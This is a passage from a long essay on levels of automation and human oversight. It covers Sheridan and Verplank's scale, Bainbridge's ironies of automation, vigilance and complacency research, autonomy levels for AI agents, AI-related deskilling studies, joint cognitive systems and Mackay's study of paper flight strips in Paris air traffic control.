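Sheridan and Verplank's wording would have excluded this case, because their level 6 gives the person plenty of time to stop the action. In the version Parasuraman and colleagues printed in 2000, level 6 allows only a restricted time for a veto, which removes the condition that made it a form of control. Human Rights Watch had noticed the problem in weapons, and counted a robot as fully autonomous if its human supervision was so limited that people were effectively out of the loop. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube,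 Langer and colleagues (2026), describes the result as an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do it.

The labels can also understate human control. If the same agent edits a draft web page, keeps the old version and reports the edit afterwards, no one can stop the edit. That makes it level 7 and seems to put people out of the loop. But the engineer can restore the old page in a minute, before any customer sees the new one. Control depends on how much time there is before the harm, which may come long after the action or in the same instant.

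### Criticisms of the levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Defense Department, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought the levels had drawn attention to the machine and away from how machine and operator work together. It also noted that a system doesn't stay at one level, because the division of work changes between phases of a mission and between the people involved, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of many. It proposed that designers instead set out which decisions they delegate, to whom and at what point in the mission, and the trade-offs they make in doing so.

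Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) went further in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, where they call it a myth that autonomy has a single dimension. They separate self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, the freedom to act without permission. An underground train may be able to drive itself even though the rules require a driver to start it at each station. A delivery robot may have permission to cross roads that it cannot cross safely. Moving up a level can mean more of either, and a machine with more freedom than ability is dangerous. They also reject using the levels as a roadmap, because that makes the top of the scale the goal.

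The collision over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002 shows that a description of one person and one machine can leave out how they fit with the other people and machines involved. A controller in Zurich told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend. Seconds later, their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) instructed them to climb, while the TCAS of an approaching cargo aircraft instructed its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard. The TCAS in both cockpits had the same level of automation and worked. But the controller had no display of the TCAS instructions, and the pilots did not all have the same understanding of which instruction took priority. A better level of automation at any one stage would not have solved this. Someone had to make the controller's procedures compatible with the equipment,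 and the international rule that now gives TCAS priority does part of this.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the scale's assumption that more automation means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy* (2020), he replaces the single scale with two axes, one for human control and one for computer automation. A bicycle is high on control and low on automation, and an airbag is the reverse. A phone camera is high on both, because it sets the focus and exposure automatically while the photographer frames the picture, sees a preview and can override the settings.

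This correction is useful, but it depends on combining many functions. The old trade-off still applies to any single function at a given moment. If the camera focuses on the face and the photographer wants the tree, one has to override the other. The camera scores high on both axes because its designers divided the functions well, and the four-stage model can already describe that division by giving each function its own level.

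Defenders of levels reply that critics attack a use the scale was never meant for. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. He had also argued, in his work on teleoperation, that designers have to decide case by case what to control by hand and what to leave to the computer. A list of ten options helps them do that without implying that the last option is the best. The dispute eventually filled a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with a paper by David Kaber that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. In the same issue, Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended levels as a choice that designers cannot avoid.

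The defence of the levels holds for design, because seeing the alternatives in order helps an engineer decide whether a system should wait for approval. It does not justify using the levels to describe a whole system or to measure progress, which are the uses that spread.

### New scales for AI agents

AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor, have brought the idea back. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), name five levels after the user's role:

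- **Operator:** the user directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- **Collaborator:** user and agent plan and work together, and either can take over a piece.
- **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
- **Approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential step.
- **Observer:** the user can follow the agent's activity and switch it off.

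They treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's ability, so a developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval. This answers part of Bradshaw and colleagues' complaint, because it separates what an agent is allowed to do from what it can do.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, instead ranks agents by how much the AI model determines what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code of its own. Dan Shapiro's *The Five Levels* (2026) applies the idea to programming and models its levels on those of driving automation. It starts with a tool that completes lines of code. At the middle level, a person reviews code that AI has mostly written, and at the top, a "dark factory" turns specifications into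 software without anyone reading the code.

All three keep Sheridan and Verplank's single scale from person to machine. Feng and colleagues also keep the approval threshold, and their approver does roughly the same job as the person at level 5. Their collaborator is newer and closer to the shared control that the 1978 scale mostly left out.

Sheridan and Verplank graded one decision at a time. This is a bigger limitation for agents, which may make thousands of decisions in an afternoon. An engineer who approves every command and one who approves a single plan in the morning both count as approvers, so a level means little unless it specifies what each approval covers. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Someone who does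 only systemic oversight would count as out of the loop for every action, but might still have more influence than anyone approving those actions.

### Degree of automation and openness

All these scales measure how much authority people hand over to the machine, whereas Simondon asks how receptive the machine stays to outside information while it works. A researcher can test the level of automation by keeping the situation the same and varying whether the person approves, refuses or stays silent. The level is high if the machine acts in every case. Testing the machine's openness instead requires keeping the division of authority the same and varying the situation. A machine that does the same thing whatever happens around it is closed.

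The route-setting system in the railway control room has four possible versions. It may follow only the timetable or also respond to train positions, arrival forecasts and the power available. In either case, it may set the route itself and report afterwards, or propose a route and wait for the controller.

| | Follows only the timetable | Responds to trains, forecasts and power |
|---|---|---|
| **Sets the route and reports afterwards (level 7)** | High automation, closed | High automation, open |
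| **Proposes a route and waits for approval (level 5)** | Lower automation, closed | Lower automation, open |

When the express runs late, both timetable versions still select its route. At level 5 the controller can refuse it, which is a real safeguard. Her refusal is also information from outside, so strictly speaking the system has a margin of indeterminacy, but that margin is limited to a yes or no, and the next proposal will come from the same timetable.

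Engineers have a term, adaptive control, for part of what Simondon means by openness. Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, distinguishes the level of automation from adaptive control, in which a controller changes its own settings as the process it controls changes. But adaptive control serves a goal that someone has already set, and Simondon would class much of it as training, not learning. He also doesn't offer a scale of his own. Openness depends on how many kinds of information a machine can take in and how far each can change what it does, but he never says how to combine these.

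On the evening of the ferry, the controller needed a way to tell the system that one train had to arrive before 22:00. Its designers could have provided that at level 5 or at level 7, so her difficulty had little to do with the level of automation. Approval would have let her reject a bad train order, perhaps several in a row, but it would not have got the full train to the coast any sooner.

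## Bainbridge's ironies of automation and the evidence on monitoring

A level of automation describes what a person is allowed to do, but after months of watching a machine work, the person may no longer be able to do it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one might expect.

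Her first two ironies concern designers, who often see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and therefore try to remove him. The first is that designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The second is that they cannot remove the operator completely. He keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, rather than the tasks people do best, which Fitts's list was supposed to give him. The remaining tasks may have little to do with one another, and the designers may have done little to support them.

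Operators are usually left with two kinds of task. They watch the automatic system for signs of failure, and when it fails, they take over or call someone more experienced.

### Watching for rare failures

Bainbridge's case against human monitoring rests on vigilance research, which studies how long people can stay alert for rare signals. Its best-known experiment comes from the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could usefully search for submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in one-second steps. The pointer took a double step twelve times in each half-hour, and the watcher had to press a key each time. People missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three.

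From this work Bainbridge concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She calls monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible". Mackworth's results are less extreme, since his watchers still caught almost three-quarters of the signals at the end of two hours. But they had 24 signals an hour to help them stay alert, while a plant operator may wait months for one.

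An automatic alarm could do the monitoring, but somebody would still have to notice when the alarm stopped working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge considers another problem more serious. If the computer's rules are fully specified, it applies them faster than a person can, to more variables and with more precise criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough to control the process, it is unclear why the operator's judgement of the results should be any better.

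Ten years later, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) published what they called the first empirical evidence that automation makes people worse at catching its failures. In four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation, forty people tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored a set of gauges.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the same set-up in detail for a group of 24 adults. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges drifted off centre. The software usually corrected it within four seconds. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to press the right key. For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, with 14 of the 16 faults corrected for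 some and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

The researchers expected steady automation to make people complacent, so that they would assume all was well and stop checking. Participants whose software varied were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with steady software caught far fewer, and the quality of their software made no significant difference. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but did not catch up.

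In the 1993 paper, the gap appeared after about 20 minutes, and only when people had other work to do. When the gauges were their only task, they detected faults very well under either kind of automation. Mackworth's watchers, by contrast, missed signals even though they had nothing else to do. Complacency in the 1993 experiment was related to how people divided their attention. It is reasonable to leave a gauge to software that catches 14 of 16 faults and concentrate on flying, but much less reasonable when the software misses almost half.

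Automation bias is a related term for errors people make when an automatic aid gives them advice. They may miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it (an omission error) or follow a wrong recommendation (a commission error). Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. It concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. It also found the bias in teams, so adding a second reviewer doesn't reliably prevent it.

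### Taking over

An operator who notices a failure in time still has to respond to it. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, so that the output rises smoothly and levels off, while an inexperienced one overshoots repeatedly. These skills fade with disuse, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. A former expert who has spent a year monitoring may therefore make the process oscillate, and he will have trouble telling whether the fault or his own adjustments are the cause. Because something has gone wrong, the process probably also needs unusual actions, which require more skill than average from an operator whose skill has declined.

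The same applies to knowledge. People recall easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching without practice can replace this, because operators probably won't understand much of it or remember it. She adds that the first automated plants had operators who used to run them by hand. The systems were "riding on their skills", which the next generation of operators would not have.

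Besides knowing the plant in general, the operator also has to know what it is doing now. Bainbridge says that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In that time they take in readings and also make predictions and decisions that they expect to need later. An operator who has to take over in seconds must act without this preparation.

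Psychologists now call this situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who did much to define it, divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with an expert system, a program that chose among options by fixed rules, and then made the system fail. People who had left more of the decisions to the system had lower situation awareness, and those with low awareness took longer to decide after it failed. They could still report the facts in front of them about as well as before, but they understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving an answer.

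Bainbridge also thought the job was bad for the people doing it. She called it "very boring but very responsible", and said it gave them no opportunity to acquire or keep the qualities the responsibility demands. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She doesn't say why, but it would have been one way to stay in practice.

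### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge sorts her remedies by how fast a failure develops. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the machine should stop it automatically. If a failure takes several minutes to develop, a person can work out the problem and respond by hand. Failures that take only seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant. For failures of intermediate speed, operators can gain time with responses they have practised on a realistic simulator until they no longer have to think about them.

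To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggests letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that is impractical, they need to practice on a simulator. A primitive one can teach the basic behavior of the process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires an expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

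One experiment lends the hands-on period some support. In the first of two studies reported in 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then automated one for ten minutes, then returned it to them. They found no lasting loss of performance afterward, and people did some of the other tasks better during the automated period. However, each group had only six members, and ten minutes is very short compared with a year of automation.

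Bainbridge also wants automatic systems to fail in a way that people can see. For example, a controller that keeps correcting for a slow leak holds the level steady and hides the leak until it is too large to correct. She therefore wants these systems to monitor the variables they control for unusual movements. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if this loses some of the efficiency the owners bought it for.

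Written procedures don't solve the problem, because they can't cover every case and somebody has to fill the gaps. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this to her own profession. Human-factors engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability and try to control it through training, procedures, design and automation. Yet few of these measures would work if people did not keep adapting them to the situation.

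Perhaps the final irony, according to Bainbridge, is that the most successful automatic systems may require the greatest investment in operator training. Operators who face frequent alarms practise diagnosis and control as part of their normal work, but operators of the most successful systems rarely have to intervene, so they get little practice. The expense of training them works against the aim of a company that automates to save on skilled staff.

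### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge reasoned mostly from particular plants and from studies that compared automation with none. By the 2010s researchers had enough experiments to ask whether the damage grows with the amount of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call the expected pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. More automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but worsen performance when it fails.

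The group's 2014 meta-analysis, with Linda Onnasch as first author, combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one of the four stages of a task, or if it automated a later stage. The original studies rarely reported the size of their effects, so the analysis relied on rank order. For each experiment it compared the order of the versions by automation with their order by performance, using Kendall's tau:

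*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

*C* is the number of pairs of versions that the two orders rank the same way, and *D* the number they rank in opposite ways. (Ties need a correction.) If the more automated version always did better, *τ* is +1, and if it always did worse, *τ* is −1. The averages were:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average *τ* with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
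| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three are statistically significant, and the fourth narrowly misses significance. On average they support the lumberjack effect, though results varied a good deal between experiments. Two of the eleven found better situation awareness with more automation, and four found no difference.

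The harm was greatest when automation went beyond gathering and analysing information and began choosing the action. In the six experiments with automation of this kind, average normal performance rose to +0.68 and average performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The second figure has strongly influenced design advice, but it appears to average only two experiments, since the other four did not measure a return to manual work. It is consistent with what Endsley and Kiris found about active and passive processing, which is a better reason to believe it than its size.

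Even a strong lumberjack effect doesn't mean that designers should automate less. Suppose automatic route-setting saves a railway 10 minutes of delay on a normal day and adds 300 minutes on a day when it fails. If it fails on a fraction *p* of days, it reduces delay overall as long as

10 · (1 − *p*) > 300 · *p*

which holds if it fails on fewer than one day in 31. But Bainbridge's final irony complicates the sum, because the 300 is not a constant. As failures become rarer the controllers get less practice, and each failure costs more. If failures can also kill people, an average is the wrong thing to look at anyway.

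### The nuclear control rooms

In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. The engineers Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would carry over to professionals, and went back to experiments in realistic nuclear simulators, most of them at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) presents four of these simulator experiments.

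In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to half power while operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the crew had kept track, and had process experts examine the 17. They concluded that the decline they had expected had not occurred. For a 1998 experiment, they tried to calculate from simulator records how automated each scenario had been, and found that almost any ranking was possible depending on what they counted. This is a problem for the idea of a degree of automation, at least in a plant where many automatic devices start and stop at different times.

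The other two experiments, both from 2002, tested software that helped operators carry out written procedures. In one, more automation made normal work more efficient and had no effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures, but the participants were mostly engineers working alone. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) is based on the other experiment, which used licensed crews. Their situation awareness increased with more automation, the reverse of the prediction, and the expected effects on workload and the handling of failures did not appear.

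Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. In the scenarios, a valve in the plant failed while the procedure software went on working, so the experiment did not test what happens when people lose their automation. The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The study had no measure of normal performance to compare with performance in a failure. Finally, the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, because they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation.

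The objection about the valve is right about the lumberjack effect as Wickens and colleagues define it. But people who supervise automation also have to notice faults in the system it controls, and the crews did that no worse with more automation. The objections about the awareness measure and the number of crews are harder to answer. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts rest on more than this one experiment. In a separate exchange about levels of automation, they write that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human-factors models had been of little use in predicting how people would perform.

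Wickens and colleagues themselves regard it as an open question whether the trade-off holds in complex real work. The experiments with students show that it exists in simple tasks, and the nuclear studies suggest that it isn't inevitable. Licensed nuclear crews train regularly in simulators and work in teams, so they already have much of what Bainbridge prescribed. This may explain the difference, though neither set of results establishes it.

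### AI and the loss of skill

AI brought the same concerns to work that had seen little automation before. In *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Endsley updated Bainbridge with five new ironies. One, that AI was still not very intelligent, soon became outdated. The others do not depend on AI being weak. She argued, for example, that people become less able to understand a system as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive, and that they find it harder to judge how far to trust a system as it communicates more naturally.

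The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

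This was an observational study, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the software to draw their attention to something. That would be closer to complacency, and they might recover from it faster, though the effect on patients in those months would have been the same.

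People reviewing AI output can fail in much the same ways Bainbridge predicted for people checking a computer's decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. All could consult a language model's advice on six written cases, but for one group the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of them. That group scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, while the group with correct advice scored 85%. The course evidently did not protect the doctors from the errors, a result one would expect from the 2010 review.

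Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), covers 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them helped where people alone outperformed the AI, but where the AI alone outperformed people, the combination tended to do worse than the AI. The second case is Bainbridge's puzzle of a weaker judge checking a stronger one, and the experiments show a measurable loss. They date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so human reviewers are now more often the weaker judge.

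The average result across decisions is only part of the case for having a reviewer. A reviewer who makes the typical result slightly worse might still be worth having if she prevents one disaster, and most of these experiments were not designed to test that.

Many people who use AI have no earlier skill to lose. catlab (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, points out that generative AI automates all four stages of a task at once, for untrained users and on any subject. Researchers found the classic effects of automation in trained operators working in a limited domain, and nobody knows whether those effects will weaken, grow or change with generative AI. Many of those operators were students who had practised for the experiment, so the contrast is somewhat less sharp than it sounds, but losing a skill is still different from never acquiring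 one.

An experiment on learning to program illustrates the second. Shen and Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), had 52 programmers complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the half with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, and those with the assistant had not been significantly faster at the tasks. Bainbridge worried about operators like these, who take charge of an automated system without having run it by hand. A company that wants its junior programmers to review AI-written code in five years has to let them learn how code works first.

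### A coordinator out of practice

Research on monitoring gives a practical reason to prefer Simondon's human coordinator to the overseer he disliked, because people are bad at watching machines. The task gets harder as the machines get better, and neither motivation nor expertise reliably solves the problem.

But they also reveal a problem that Simondon did not consider. His model for the coordinator is a conductor, who is busy throughout each concert and rehearses between concerts. The controller in the railway example is busy only when the four systems conflict. The more open the machines are, the more they adjust to each other without her, and on most days she has nothing to coordinate. If engineers program the software to handle each new kind of conflict, as they could with the ferry times, she is left with only the problems that nobody has met before and loses the smaller ones she would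 have practised on. Ten years later, her successor may never have worked out a train order by hand.

Simondon missed this because he attributes the ability to solve problems to human beings as living things, in contrast to machines, and an ability people have by nature doesn't seem to need upkeep. Bainbridge treats problem-solving as an ability people have only while they use it. None of the experiments asked people to make several machines compatible, so applying their results to the coordinator is an inference. Bainbridge's remark that scheduling and diagnosis need practice, just as manual control does, comes closest to the coordinator's work, since a controller who decides which train to hold back is doing both.

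If the inference is right, an organizer who is permanently present can still be useless when the ensemble needs her. She has to do some of the coordinating regularly, even when the machines could run without her. The railway could have her set the train order herself for an hour of each shift while the automatic signals kept the trains apart, though this would delay some trains by a few minutes.

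## Ergonomics that treats people and machines as one working system

Most experiments on monitoring put one person in front of one automatic aid. Another branch of human-factors research studies whole workplaces, where several people and machines depend on each other, and treats coordination as the hardest thing to design. This branch comes closer to Simondon than any other engineering work on automation, and he had read some of its French forerunners.

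### Simondon and the French work analysts

Simondon's lectures of 1964–65, published as *Cours sur la perception*, end with the practical uses of research on perception. He discusses the *Human Engineering Guide for Equipment Designers* (1954), a handbook on controls, displays and workplaces by the American Wesley Woodson, and three French psychologists, André Ombredane, Jean-Marie Faverge and Jacques Leplat. The American and French work had a similar aim. The French edition of Woodson's guide, *L'adaptation de la machine à l'homme* (1956), has the same title as the book that Faverge, Leplat and Guiguet published two years later.

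Like Fitts and his colleagues, these researchers wanted to change the job instead of selecting workers to suit it. The philosopher Xavier Guchet explains in *Pour un humanisme technologique* (2010) that they aimed for a job anyone could do. In 1953 Leplat defined the field as the study of the human–machine system, taken as a whole, to make it more efficient. Ombredane and Faverge's *L'analyse du travail* ("The Analysis of Work", 1955) described jobs in terms of communication (what signals reach a worker and what the worker does about them) instead of aptitude.

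Simondon stressed their finding that workers often rely on information from sources that neither the machine's builder nor the organizer of the workstation planned for. These sources tend to be closer to the handling of the work than the official ones, and they give more continuous feedback because the worker doesn't have to stop and consult anything. A machinist may hear from the pitch of a lathe that the tool is getting blunt, although the builder provided only a speed dial. Simondon's carpenter similarly feels through the plane whether the shaving lifts cleanly. An engineer who moves the machinist to a control room will probably include the dial there but not the sound of the lathe.

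In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*, Simondon called human engineering's search for the best arrangement of controls and signals extremely useful, but said it did not go far enough. Guchet traces this criticism to the idea of adaptation, since the human engineers wanted to fit the machine to the person so that the pair would produce more. Simondon thought that a person and a machine can exchange information only if the person already has a technical culture, a stock of ideas about machines that gives the signals meaning. For example, a well-placed pressure gauge is little use to someone who doesn't know what the pressure does.

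The sociologist Michel Crozier was harsher in 1951, attacking human engineering as a set of techniques for keeping American factory workers docile, though he was thinking more of training and counselling programmes than of the design of dials. Guchet thinks Simondon paid too little attention to this side of the field.

### Prescribed work and actual work

Ombredane and Faverge separated the question of what there is to do in a job from the question of how workers do it. Later French ergonomists named the two *travail prescrit* (prescribed work) and *travail réel* (actual work). Prescribed work consists of the goals and procedures that management sets. Actual work is what people do to get the result in conditions that management did not foresee.

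Actual work can differ greatly from the official rules, even where rules matter a great deal. In Wendy Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* (1999), a field study of air traffic control rooms, one controller told her that traffic could fall by half or more if controllers followed the rules exactly. Mackay did not check the figure. But "working to rule" is an effective form of strike in many trades, and it would not work if the rules described the job completely.

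If designers know only the prescribed work, that is what they will automate. According to Mackay, the software engineers at the French air traffic research centre based their understanding of the job on official rules and documents. They broke it into separate tasks and usually gave each controller separate responsibilities, which made the software simpler. In the control room, the controllers' responsibilities overlapped. They listened to each other's telephone calls, checked each other's notes and stepped in to help without being asked. Software designed the engineers' way could perform every task in the documents and still make it harder for controllers to help each other.

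### Joint cognitive systems

The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel and the American researcher David Woods turned this concern with whole workplaces into a general approach. In *Cognitive Systems Engineering: New Wine in New Bottles* (1983), they proposed studying the person and the machine as one system, and objected to describing each separately and then joining the descriptions with an interface. They later called this a joint cognitive system, meaning people and machines that together keep some process under control. An analyst judges the system by how well the whole keeps control when conditions change.

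The boundary of the system depends on the purpose of the analysis. In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), Hollnagel and Woods count something as part of the system if it matters for keeping control and the system can control it. For a crew flying an airliner, the engines are part of the system. The weather matters too, but nobody can control it, so it belongs to the environment.

Whether an analyst finds a fault can depend on where they draw the system's boundary. An analyst who examined either cockpit alone at Überlingen would find collision-avoidance equipment that worked. The fault is plain when the system includes both crews, their equipment and the controller in Zurich, because these people and machines had no shared way to resolve a conflict between two instructions.

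Hollnagel also distinguishes four modes of control. In scrambled control, the choice of the next action is close to random. In opportunistic control, the system reacts to whatever stands out at the moment. Tactical control means following a known plan or procedure, and strategic control means looking further ahead and weighing the goals themselves. On the evening of the ferry, the four railway systems were under tactical control because each followed its rules correctly. The controller made control strategic by asking what purpose the evening's traffic served.

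Like Simondon, Hollnagel and Woods start from the group of people and machines, but they disagree with him about the human's place in it. Simondon holds that people and machines differ in kind and that only people can make an ensemble's machines compatible. Hollnagel and Woods define the parts of a system by what they contribute to control, so a machine could fill the coordinator's role if it coordinated the others well. Their approach gives a good reason to design for coordination without showing that the coordinator has to be human.

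### Why a machine doesn't simply take over a task

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Sidney Dekker and Woods (2002) used this approach to criticize Fitts's list and its successors. MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods objected to the assumption that a machine can replace a person at one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged, which critics of automation call the substitution myth. In their view, automation changes the work itself. People drop some skills, acquire others and invent new routines to deal with the machine.

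Suppose a railway automates the ordering of trains at a junction. The controller no longer works out the order, but she has to keep the software's data up to date, guess what it will do next and notice when it is working from a wrong assumption. None of these tasks existed before, so nobody could have assigned them from a list comparing her with the software.

Dekker and Woods made the same complaint about the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, because it still treats design as deciding how much of each stage to give to the machine. They proposed a different question about people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?" Part of their answer was to change displays, most of which show the current state of a process one value at a time. They wanted displays that show changes and events, help people see what will happen next, and form patterns in which an abnormality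 stands out at a glance.

The critics are right that nobody can predict the effects of a task allocation from the allocation alone, but designers still have to make one. The railway must decide whether the software may set a route without approval, however well the controller works with it. In the procedure of Parasuraman and colleagues, designers already revise an allocation that affects people badly. The criticism applies most strongly to treating the allocation as finished on the day the system opens. Since nobody can foresee all the new work, somebody has to watch how people use the machine and then change it.

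### Automation as a team player

If coordination is the hard part, machines ought to do some of it. Gary Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) set out what this would take in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They began with human teams, whose members share a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and to prevent or repair misunderstandings. Members who can no longer do their part are expected to tell the others.

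The table applies six of their requirements to the railway's route-setting system.

| A team player should | In the railway control room |
|---|---|
| Be predictable | The controller can tell which train the system will release next |
| Be open to direction | She can give it a new priority, such as the ferry, while it is running |
| Make its status and intentions clear | It shows that it is about to release five trains, and why |
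| Pick up signals from the others | It registers that the voltage system has started to limit power |
| Negotiate goals | If the ferry conflicts with another connection, it offers alternatives |
| Help manage attention | It warns her early, and doesn't interrupt an urgent call over a small delay |

Openness to direction is what the controller lacked on the evening of the ferry, when a veto would not have helped her.

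Klein and colleagues also found a conflict among their requirements. The more a machine adapts to people and circumstances, the harder it is for people to predict, and they may become reluctant to change how they work in case the machine changes too. This is a difficulty for Simondon, who ranks machines higher the more outside information can alter what they do, but says little about whether anyone can still anticipate them. Unpredictable machines would be hard for his human coordinator to manage, just as an orchestra would be hard to conduct if all its players adjusted freely to everything they heard.

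A partial solution is to limit what the machine may adapt. The railway's engineers did this when they let reports of train positions change only the order of the trains. The controller can be sure that the trains will not collide, even when unsure which will come next. Designers therefore have to decide which parts of a machine's operation to leave open to adaptation, as well as how many.

### The paper flight strips

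In Mackay's detailed study of air traffic control in Paris, coordination depended on paper in ways no software designer had planned for. The French research centre had asked her to help controllers move from paper to "more modern" computer systems, but by the end of the study she recommended keeping the paper.

A flight strip is a narrow piece of card with the details of one flight. Mackay and her colleagues spent four months with a team of controllers at the Athis-Mons centre, near Orly airport, which managed air traffic over about a fifth of France. They took detailed notes on more than 100 hours of work, filmed almost half of it, and then compared eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands.

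At Athis-Mons two or three controllers usually shared a desk. The radar controller talked to the pilots and handled up to 20 aircraft, and the planning controller dealt with incoming traffic and neighbouring sectors, the blocks of airspace into which the sky is divided. A few minutes before an aircraft arrived, a printer produced its strip. One that Mackay reproduces is for an Air France flight from Bordeaux to Orly:

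1. The strip shows the aircraft's type and speed, its approved altitude of 31,000 feet and the times at which it should pass each beacon on its route.
2. The controller circles the code for Orly, so that a glance down the column will pick out the aircraft about to descend to the airport.
3. He agrees with the pilot on a descent to 25,000 feet, writes the new level and underlines it. The underlined figure is the legal record of their agreement.
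4. He draws a V over a later beacon, which means that the pilot may fly straight there and skip two others. This saves time but makes a conflict with crossing traffic more likely.

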